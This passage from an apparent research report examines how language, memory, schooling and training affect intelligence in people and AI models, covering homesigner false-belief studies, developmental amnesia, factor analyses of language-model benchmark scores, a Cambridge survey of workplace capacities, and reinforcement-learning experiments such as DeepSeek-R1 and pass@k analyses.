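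Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested deaf adults who had never joined a signing community. These "homesigners" work, get on well with people, and communicate with their hearing families through gestures they invented. Each participant picked the best of three plates of biscuits and discovered that the fullest plate held fakes. A newcomer then arrived, and the participant could earn a little money by predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. A second test used a matchbox containing a key. The comparison groups were signers from the first generation at the Nicaraguan schools and hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling.

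| Group | Passed the biscuit test | Passed the matchbox test |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-generation signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing adults with little or no schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

All the homesigners could say what another person saw from the other side of a table, so they understood that people have different views of things, but they could not predict what a mistaken person would choose. Four people is a very small sample, though. If homesigners had the same one-in-two chance of passing the biscuit test as the hearing adults, all four would fail it one time in 16. Half of the hearing adults failed despite having spoken Spanish all their lives, which is hard to explain by language alone. Schooling probably helps with this kind of test too. Five of the six first-generation signers had taken the same test ten years earlier and had not improved since.

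*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a 2025 review, describes a study of deaf young adults in which a small group of native signers did no better than the other deaf participants on advanced tests, and all the deaf participants did worse than hearing people. The tests were probably in writing, which may have put the deaf participants at a disadvantage. Even so, the studies of young signers, the Nicaraguan results and the improvement over two years together make a good case that missing language in childhood delays the understanding of false beliefs and sometimes prevents it. Missing language may also impair spatial thinking. Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition*, compared two generations of Nicaraguan signers and concluded that mature spatial thinking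 depends on learning particular parts of spatial language.

### Memory and damage to the brain

In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem's team described three young people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure that helps form memories. One was injured at birth and the others at ages four and nine. Their hippocampi were 43% to 61% of the normal volume, and they had severe difficulty remembering events. Yet *Slowly learned but not forgotten* reports that they had reached normal levels of intelligence, literacy and general knowledge. Doctors call the condition developmental amnesia.

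Jon, the best-known patient with developmental amnesia, had an IQ of 114 at age 28, according to *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, although both his hippocampi were about half the normal size. He could not reliably find his way or describe what he had done earlier in the day. *Refining understanding of working memory buffers through the construct of binding* reports that another man, KA, had an IQ of 97 but scored 53 on a comparable memory scale. These are single cases, and doctors may be more likely to write up a patient whose intelligence is strikingly intact. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* also questions whether such patients learn facts as normally as the early reports claimed.

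An IQ test takes an hour or two in a quiet room, and the tester keeps track of what has to be done next, so amnesia affects test scores much less than it affects daily life. Children with developmental amnesia lose their belongings, get lost, and forget messages and what the class did that day. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* describes them as unable to gain the independence normal for their age and heavily reliant on family and teachers. Jon found work difficult because of his memory and became a gardener's assistant, according to *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology*. If general intelligence is judged only by IQ scores, remembering events seems to contribute almost nothing to it, but it seems to contribute a great deal if performance at work is also counted.

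Damage to other parts of the brain does lower scores on tests of general intelligence. In 2010 Jan Gläscher and colleagues compared the location of brain damage in 241 patients with their scores on the general factor. Lower scores were associated with damage to a limited network in the frontal and parietal lobes, including the fibres that connect distant regions. Gläscher's team suggested that general intelligence depends on connections between regions that handle language, space, working memory and the control of thought. This kind of map shows where damage is linked to lower scores, but it does not show how much each faculty contributes, because a stroke or tumour rarely removes exactly one.

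### Whether losing language or memory costs most

The evidence only partly supports the view that losing language or memory harms a person more than losing a sense or the ability to move. None of these losses seems to lower intelligence test scores very much. The children with spinal muscular atrophy, the best-known amnesic patients and the late signers in Nicaragua all scored in the normal range on the tests they took. In daily life, amnesia takes away independence, but so does paralysis, and losing movement is among the losses that most reduce what a person can do. A child with type 1 atrophy who needs a ventilator depends on other people at least as much as Jon does.

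Lacking language holds back other faculties more than lacking sight or movement does. Blind children understand false beliefs at most a year or two late, and children who cannot walk reason about as well as other children, but some people who went without language in childhood never learn to predict what a mistaken person will do. Losing memory for events leaves vocabulary, reading and reasoning surprisingly intact. However, patients with developmental amnesia can still learn facts, and a child who could not would presumably never learn to talk. The losses also differed in completeness. The blind participants had almost no sight, while the amnesic patients had some hippocampal tissue and the homesigners had their gestures.

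A more serious difficulty is that blind and paralysed people live among others who see and move, and who tell them what they have found out. One of the researchers quoted in Medical Xpress' *Flamingoes, elephants and sharks* (2019) says that blind city dwellers know about elephants because elephants are part of a culture they share with sighted people. A species without sight would have to approach elephants and feel them to learn about them, and would know far less about animals and almost nothing about stars. Blind people also inherit a brain that evolved in ancestors who could see, which is one reason to be careful about extending these results to language models trained without senses. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe attribute the normal brain responses of blind adults partly to innate factors.

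So these studies probably underestimate what sight and movement are worth to humanity as a whole, but they do not underestimate language in the same way. The homesigners also lived among people who understood false beliefs, and watching them for 30 years was not enough to learn the skill. People learn what others have discovered with their eyes or hands mostly through language, so language helps blind or paralysed people partly by letting them benefit from what others can see and do. Culture accumulates through the same mechanism. This reliance on language also suggests that losing two capacities can be much worse than the separate losses would indicate. The children with type 1 atrophy who did badly at matching pairs could neither move much nor speak easily, though they were also more seriously ill than the children who did well.

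### Adding capacity instead of losing it

If working memory contributes to intelligence, strengthening it should improve people's performance on tasks they have not practised. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises a meta-analysis of 87 studies of such training. Trained participants did about 0.8 standard deviations better than control groups on the exercises they had practised or very similar ones, and about 0.3 better on other tests of working memory. On tests of verbal and non-verbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic, the average gain was under 0.1 standard deviations, or less than 1.5 IQ points.

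People who expect to improve may try harder, so a good trial gives the control group some other training. *Cognitive Training*, a review of several meta-analyses, found that when trials use such control groups, the benefit to skills unlike those practised is close to zero, including for video games and music lessons. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports a randomised trial of six weeks' online training. Participants got better at the exercises but gained no more on intelligence tests than people who had trained their processing speed or had no training. They also did not improve convincingly on other tests of working memory.

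These trials show that the training programmes don't work as advertised. They are weaker evidence about how working memory itself affects intelligence, because the programmes barely increased it. If each additional standard deviation of working memory added half a standard deviation to intelligence, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations in working memory would raise IQ by about two points, which is only slightly more than the meta-analysis is consistent with. Measuring the effect properly would require increasing people's working memory by much more than a few weeks of exercises can.

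School has a clearer effect. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* reports that another meta-analysis, of 142 estimates from 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, found that an extra year of education raises IQ by roughly 1 to 5 points. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect of higher education on intelligence* gives the results by type of study: 5.2 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.1 for an extra year of basic education and 1.2 for an extra year of higher education. It describes the designs of the basic education studies as strong but questions the higher education figure. Researchers compared people with the same earlier test scores, but such scores are imprecise, so those who went on to university may already have been somewhat more intelligent than their scores indicated.

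The best evidence on schooling comes from changes that pupils did not choose. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability, or in Specific Skills?* reports that economists used the military's tests of more than 100,000 men aged about 19 to estimate a gain of 3.7 IQ points per extra year. A year at school involves hundreds of hours of varied work, compared with about 10 or 12 hours of a single memory task in typical training studies, so its larger effect is not surprising.

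It is less clear what the extra points reflect. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that schools mainly teach knowledge and specific skills, and that any effect on reasoning or memory may come partly from better strategies and more practice at taking tests. If a Norwegian boy gained four points, we can't tell from his total score whether he became better at thinking in general or learned more words and arithmetic, which also earn marks.

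## Statistics of test scores in people and AI models

An IQ score adds up results from tests as different as vocabulary and mental arithmetic. This makes some sense because people who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called g, caused it. Researchers have recently started to analyse the scores of AI models in the same way. This looks like a promising way to find a capacity that raises performance on every task, if one exists. But the statistics describe how systems differ from one another, which can be a poor guide to what happens when one system changes.

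### From a table of scores to a general factor

The calculation starts with the correlation between two tests, which is 1 if their scores rise together in exact proportion and 0 if the score on one does not help predict the score on the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that people's scores across a wide range of ability tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. It then calculates the same figures for language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text. The table gives the results for four tests: arithmetic word problems, elementary mathematics, questions about passages on US history, and sentences in which the model has to work out what a missing word refers to.

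| | Word problems | Elementary maths | US history | Missing words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Word problems** | 1 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| **Elementary maths** | 0.62 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| **US history** | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.89 |
| **Missing words** | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 1 |

Every correlation in this matrix is positive, a pattern that psychologists call a positive manifold. The next step is to put all the tests on the same scale, by measuring each score in standard deviations above or below the average. A statistician then looks for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from one model to the next, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and for the table above it is:

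general score = 0.51 × word problems + 0.43 × elementary maths + 0.53 × US history + 0.53 × missing words

Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, so the four have a total variance of 4. The general score has a variance of 2.94, or 73% of the total. If the tests had been unrelated, no component would have accounted for more than 25%.

The percentage of variance that the first component accounts for depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they are related. When K tests all correlate at r, it is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. With a correlation of 0.45, as in people, this is 59% for four tests and 50% for twelve. Some researchers instead use factor analysis, a related method that excludes the variance unique to each test and so usually gives a lower figure. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40%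 to 50% of the variance.

Two models can also reach the same general score in different ways. A model that is two standard deviations above average on the history test and average on the other three tests gets 1.06. So does a model that is about half a standard deviation above average on all four tests.

### Three explanations for the same correlations

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the general factor (g) as a statistical regularity, which hardly anyone disputes, from the claim that a single thing in the mind causes it. A price index summarises prices without causing them to rise, and g may likewise summarise test scores without causing them.

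Spearman believed that test scores have a common cause, which he thought of as mental energy. Arthur Jensen, a later psychologist, suggested that the cause was the speed or efficiency of the nervous system. If they were right, practising one kind of test should do little for scores on the others, because a score only reflects the underlying cause. Improving that cause would raise every score at once, so an AI developer would do well to look for its equivalent in AI models and worry less about separate skills.

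Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations between test scores could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated processes of equal importance, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will then share about 25 processes, and their scores will correlate at 25/50, or 0.5, which is close to what psychologists find. If overlap explains the correlations, improving one process helps only with the tasks that use it, so its contribution depends on how many tasks do. Working memory might therefore contribute a great deal and the ability to recognize pitch very little.

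In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, that abilities help each other grow. A child who knows more words finds reading easier and learns more from books, including more words. Improving one ability would then gradually improve others, and would do so more in a child than in an adult. If something similar happens in AI models, a capacity present early in training could improve other abilities more than the same capacity added to a finished model.

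All three explanations predict a matrix full of positive correlations, so finding one doesn't show which explanation is right. The training experiments described earlier don't either. In those experiments, weeks of working-memory exercises barely improved other abilities. That could be because scores only reflect a deeper cause, but it could also be because the exercises hardly changed working memory, or because abilities take years to strengthen one another.

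### One factor or several in AI models

Language models are convenient to study because there are thousands of them and each can answer thousands of questions. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and removed near-copies, which left 591. They chose 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

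That is more than in people, partly because longer tests give more reliable scores, and reliable scores correlate better. But the average correlation was still 0.63 among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer. Ilić and Gignac also expected four narrower factors below the general one, one for each of their four kinds of test, but found only one, which combined reading with specialised knowledge. The reasoning tests did not form a separate factor.

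*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found an even stronger general factor. This single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models. Every benchmark was closely related to the factor.

An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one. Burnell and colleagues labelled them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Together the three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. They correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so there could still be a general factor above them. The sample was small and the three-factor model fitted the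 data poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where Ilić and Gignac regarded 0.95 as acceptable.

The 2023 study did find one pattern that a single general ability could not easily produce. Models that had gone through instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). Burnell and colleagues concluded that a change that improves one ability might damage another. Many of the 29 models belonged to a few families, such as GPT-3, so other differences between the families could explain part of the pattern.

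How general the factor looks also depends on which tests are included. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of vision, memory span or speed, and thought this narrow selection had plausibly inflated their figure. In their 2026 study, Haznitrama and colleagues analysed existing benchmarks and also gave ten recent models three tests that psychologists use on patients. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rules behind a grid of patterns and fills in the missing one. The models' scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to establish that the true correlation is near zero, but the result suggests that solving visual puzzles is at least partly separate from what most benchmarks measure.

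In another test, participants searched boxes for hidden tokens without rechecking boxes they had already ruled out. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so their difficulty was remembering. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. In one case, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the picture. A person and a model with the same low score on this test may lack different capacities, but a factor analysis of their scores would treat them as alike.

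### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer examined whether the general factor changes as AI develops. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and divided that period into four parts. The table shows his results for the models with scores on all four main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school word problems, competition mathematics and programming.

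| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the peak to a time when every company took the same approach, training larger models on more data, so all skills improved together. The fall came as companies began to specialise and introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He thinks a second dimension may be emerging that separates searching deeply for a solution from recalling a wide range of facts.

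The last row is very weak evidence for this. Four models are too few for any significance test on four benchmarks, as Krakauer acknowledges, and in every analysis large enough to test, a second component was no stronger than chance would produce. Leading models had also come close to full marks on some benchmarks by then, so there were few differences left to correlate. Even if the average correlation of 0.43 is accurate, it is about what psychologists find in people, and would mean that the models still had a general factor but had become as varied in their abilities as humans are.

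Comparing the two middle periods gives somewhat better evidence. With a fifth benchmark on graduate-level science added, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. But when Krakauer pooled all the models on the original four benchmarks, the share stayed above 90% throughout. Pooling hides a recent decline because later models did much better than early ones on every benchmark, and this gap outweighs any differences between models of the same age.

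Krakauer also subtracted the general component from the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that beneath the general factor, progress in one skill comes at the expense of another. The arithmetic alone would produce much of this. When five tests have nearly equal weights, as these did, the remainders must add up to about zero for each model, which forces the average correlation to about −0.25 even if no skill harms any other. The grouping of the tests is more informative. Competition mathematics grouped with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, both in this analysis and in one that removed the effect of time instead.

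### Why models' scores rise together

AI models improve at many tasks at once, so a strong correlation between mathematics and programming scores does not mean that a model that gets better at mathematics will get better at programming. Similarly, camera quality correlates strongly with processor speed across phones of the past twenty years because manufacturers improved both every year, but a better camera does not make the processor faster.

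Improvement over time accounts for only part of the general factor. When Krakauer removed the steady upward trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The remaining correlations were all positive, so models that scored above the trend on one benchmark usually did so on the others too.

Model size is another likely reason. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so if a method ignores size, the effect of size will look like general ability. Kearns proposes a method in which size influences a set of abilities, which in turn influence test scores. On his data, the dominant factor disappeared. The method also predicted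 scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing approach based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power.

Size cannot be the whole explanation, though. Ilić and Gignac estimated that the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, accounts for about a quarter of the variation in their general factor. Most of the gain in that factor came below 10 billion parameters. They had no figures for the amount or quality of training data, which also vary between models and could account for much of the rest.

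The models also share a lot of training data, since most developers use large collections of text from the internet. If this text contains plenty of both history and law, models that absorb more of it will improve at both, even if neither subject helps with the other. Developers also work to improve scores on the benchmarks they know their customers look at. Many models are modified versions of the same original. To limit this last problem, Ilić and Gignac removed models with the same number of parameters and similar names, but two modified versions of one model can have quite different names.

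Because of these influences, a capacity's place in the general factor cannot show how much that capacity contributes to general intelligence. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a set of algebra and statistics questions had the strongest relationship with the factor, at 0.96. Learning mathematics might train the careful, step-by-step work that other tasks need, or the models with the best data and the most computing power might be the best at mathematics as well as at other tasks. To distinguish between these explanations, someone would have to improve one model's mathematics without directly changing anything else, then see whether its other abilities changed.

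Ilić and Gignac also leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or general achievement, meaning how much a model has learned. Intelligence tests are supposed to present unfamiliar problems, but a model may have seen similar questions during training. If the factor measures achievement, adding more knowledge might raise a model's scores without making it better at solving new problems.

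### What workers say their jobs require

Factor analysis gives a test more weight when its scores vary together with scores on other tests, whether or not anyone needs the skill it measures. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, a University of Cambridge report from August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues instead asked 410 people, in jobs ranging from warehouse work to programming, what their work demands. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as problem solving or building rapport. For each activity, they imagined building a robot to help with it, picked the five capacities the robot would need most from a separate list of 18, and divided 100 points among those five.

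Respondents gave the most points to planning, semantic memory (knowledge of facts and concepts), working memory, language and procedural memory (knowing how to do things) in nearly every activity. Ratings differed between jobs mostly for secondary capacities. Warehouse workers gave more points to spatial reasoning than others did, and people in hospitality and sales gave more to understanding what others think and feel. Respondents recruited through companies and those recruited online agreed closely, so the ranking is probably a reliable record of what workers believe.

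The respondents may still be wrong about what the work needs. Prunty and colleagues point out that people use many capacities automatically and find them hard to report. Few respondents chose object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. A warehouse worker without it would not know that boxes still existed behind a closed door, but nobody thinks of it as a qualification because every adult has it. Correlations also fail to reveal the importance of a capacity that everyone tested has, as in the example of the household robots that could all see.

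In the other half of the study, Prunty and colleagues tested six AI models from Google and OpenAI on about 19,500 existing benchmark questions. Two AI models rated how much of each capacity every question required, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two capacities because the raters disagreed about them, and merged the other 16 into eight groups because difficult questions tended to require several at once. They then estimated each model's level in each group from its right and wrong answers, using a formula in which one weak capacity can make a correct answer unlikely even if the others are strong. The table gives averages for the six models. The estimated levels are logarithmic, so a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7.

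| Group of capacities | Correct answers on questions that need it | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | 59% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 65% | 4.08 |
| Language | 59% | 4.02 |
| Integrating and controlling information | 59% | 3.70 |
| Memory for events | 56% | 3.23 |
| Planning and mental simulation | 57% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning (using objects and causes to reach a goal) | 57% | 1.22 |
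| Object permanence | 46% | 0.29 |

The models were therefore strong in semantic memory and language, two of the capacities that workers valued most, and weak in planning, which workers also valued highly. The evidence that better planning would add the most to these models' usefulness is weaker than the last column suggests. The models correctly answered 59% of the questions that need language and 57% of those that need planning. More than nine in ten questions need both, so the large gap in estimated levels comes from how the statistical model attributes each mistake to a capacity. It did this well in simulations, but the simulated AI models followed the same assumptions as the method.

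The scales for different capacities may not match either. Prunty and colleagues do not assume that a high demand on planning is equivalent to a high demand on language, so comparing two models' planning scores is safer than comparing one model's planning and language scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 on planning, and the next best model scored only 2.37. AI models can evidently differ a great deal in planning, and an average over six of them does not show how good the best one was.

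None of the six models was the strongest available in August 2026, and some, such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano, were small, inexpensive versions. They worked without tools, whereas companies often give models external memory and planning software. A program that keeps track of where things are, for example, could partly make up for poor object permanence. No model did any of the respondents' jobs, so the study compares opinions about work with performance on written questions. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the study to decide which tasks are worth a trial. They add that a model may do a task differently from a person. Human programmers rely heavily on planning, for instance, while a model may manage by recognising patterns it has seen before.

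### Weights chosen by decision

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Bengio and colleagues chose to give equal weight to each broad ability in their score, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing. By Krakauer's summary, they define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues based their score on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of factor analyses. The theory puts the general factor at the top, broad abilities in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom.

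The theory does not require equal weights. In people, reasoning with unfamiliar material is usually more closely related to the general factor than other abilities, so weights taken from the data would favour it. The workers in the Cambridge study would presumably favour planning and knowledge. But equal weights are transparent, and they prevent a developer from getting a high score by perfecting one or two abilities and neglecting the rest.

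The choice of weights can decide which of two systems scores higher overall. Suppose one model scores 90 for language and 30 for planning, and another scores 60 for both. With equal weights, both average 60. If planning counts twice as much as language, the second model wins by 60 to 50, and if language counts twice as much as planning, the first wins by 70 to 60.

In a weighted average, high scores on some abilities can also offset the lack of another. If ten abilities counted equally, a system with full marks on nine and no lasting memory would score 90%. Jon, the man with developmental amnesia, had an above-average IQ for much the same reason.

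## Experiments that give AI models longer reasoning, memory or tools

AI developers can copy a model exactly, which nobody can do with a child or a chimpanzee. They can therefore train one copy on mathematics and compare it with a copy that did not get this training to see whether its other abilities improve too. They can also run the same model twice with different memory or tools. Such experiments measure a capacity's contribution much more directly than statistical analyses of test scores do, although training meant to improve one capacity often changes others.

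### How rewards for correct answers produce long reasoning

A language model does better on hard problems if it writes out intermediate steps before answering. Developers used to teach this with examples written by people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that a model could learn it from rewards alone.

DeepSeek started with a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program then checked the final answers, for example by running the model's code on test cases, and rewarded the correct ones. There was also a small formal requirement to mark where the reasoning ended and the answer began, but nobody graded the reasoning itself. The training method compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

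advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and each correct answer gets a reward of 1, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question.

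On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had taught the model to check its work. The increase in these words does not prove that checking improved accuracy, but there is some evidence that longer reasoning did. Late in training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped.

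Some of this gain may not be new reasoning. Base models often answer in the wrong format, so part of the early improvement could come from learning the right one. DeepSeek also acknowledges that the base model was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. That data may have included many examples of careful reasoning before training with rewards began.

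This first model's answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore went back to the base model, trained it on thousands of example conversations, and then applied reinforcement learning (training by reward). The table gives scores before and after that last step.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 57.5% | 63.5% |
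| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 66.1% | 70.7% |
| Broad knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 74.1% | 83.8% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 17.8% | 28.2% |
| Following instructions about format (IF-Eval) | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| General requests, judged by another model (ArenaHard) | 77.0% | 73.2% |

The gains extended to science and general knowledge but not to the last two tests. Some of the gains only restored lost performance, because training on the example conversations had made the model worse at certain tasks. The first model, which never saw those examples, scored 30.3% on the short factual questions, and reinforcement learning after the examples brought the second model almost back to that level.

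### Whether training on mathematics helps elsewhere

DeepSeek rewarded several kinds of problem at once, so its results cannot show what mathematics alone contributes. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning and received only the correct answers. The other learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated full solutions from a larger model. Each average below covers four tests, except those in the third row, which omit a planning test.

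| Kind of test | Base model | Rewarded for correct answers | Imitated solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Other reasoning without planning | 36.6 | 46.2 | 37.5 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0 for the rewarded copy, but its four scores average 51.0.)

Both copies improved about equally at mathematics, but only the rewarded one kept its other abilities. For example, its score for following instructions stayed at about 70, while the imitating copy's fell from 69 to 42. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models and found that most that did well in mathematics had not improved in other areas. Those trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains more often. How a developer adds a capacity can therefore matter as much as the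 choice of capacity.

The planning test inflates the average gains in other reasoning. Scores on it rose from 10.7 to 65.4 in the rewarded copy and to 68.6 in the imitating copy, far more than on any other test in that group. Such a large gain from both kinds of training suggests that the base model had mostly failed to answer in the expected form. Without this test, the rewarded copy gained about 10 points on average and the imitating copy about one. The rewarded copy's gain is still substantial, since the remaining tests cover programming, science and medicine and it was trained only on mathematics problems.

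Huan and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that training by reward changes a model less than training by imitation, because the model learns from its own attempts instead of someone else's answers. On mathematics, the rewarded copy's internal activity shifted less than half as much as the imitating copy's. But on tasks that need little reasoning, where the two copies' scores differed most, the shifts were nearly the same size (36.9 and 38.2). The explanation fits better with their measurements of next-word probabilities, which stayed closer to the base model's in the rewarded copy on every kind of task.

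A developer who wants broad gains can also train on a broad range of tasks. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used prolonged reinforcement learning to train a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model and reported improvements of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% in logic puzzles. Because the training covered many kinds of task, these figures provide little evidence about whether training on one kind improves performance on others. They show that the same method can improve one skill several times as much as another, which could contribute to the weaker correlations that Krakauer found among recent models' scores.

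### Whether training adds ability or brings it out

A model that solves more problems after training may have gained a new ability, or it may now use one it already had more reliably. The second possibility would make reinforcement learning a form of elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, then

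pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If reinforcement learning taught models to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead of the original model however many attempts both get.

Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart did. They found similar results in programming and visual reasoning. To check whether the base model was just guessing, the researchers read all its correct solutions to the hardest problems it solved in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution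 had valid reasoning. They concluded that training makes good solutions more frequent but does not create new ones, and that it makes some solutions too rare to find. However, a model that learned from a stronger model's solutions could solve problems that its own base model could not.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that poor pass@256 results are to be expected after ordinary training. Suppose the model solves a problem once in eight attempts during training. If that reflects its true chance of success, it is already almost certain to solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so more practice on it cannot improve that score. But more practice can make the model settle on one approach and abandon others that it would have needed for other problems. In their experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model,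 extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised accuracy on two difficult benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

When Chen and colleagues restricted training to problems on which all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Their method scores a wrong answer as −1, so the model can still learn from failure to avoid a bad approach. The rise in pass@256 is better evidence of new ability than their other finding, that ordinary training made some previously unsolved problems solvable. Some of those problems may have been solvable before training, because a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

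Both teams used models whose original training data they did not control. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. The original training covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths and checked every step of the solutions as well as the answer.

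On problems as long as those in the models' original training data, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not the share solved in 128 attempts, as Yue and colleagues also found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, did expand what the models could do, even on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems that were much too hard helped little. Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the "edge of competence". Reinforcement learning could also transfer skills to a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, if examples from that setting had made up at least 1% of the original data, but not if they had made up 0.1% or less.

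This explains much of the disagreement, but the models had only 100 million parameters and the problems all had the same structure. Other experiments test whether larger models can combine known skills in new ways:

- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills. They usually improved at each skill, but training on greatest common divisors and on the roots of polynomials did not help with problems that required both. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy.
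- *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to the first was needed for the second. Training on these pairs instead of single problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4%.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on and forms of calculation they had not seen, but some lopsided forms remained difficult.

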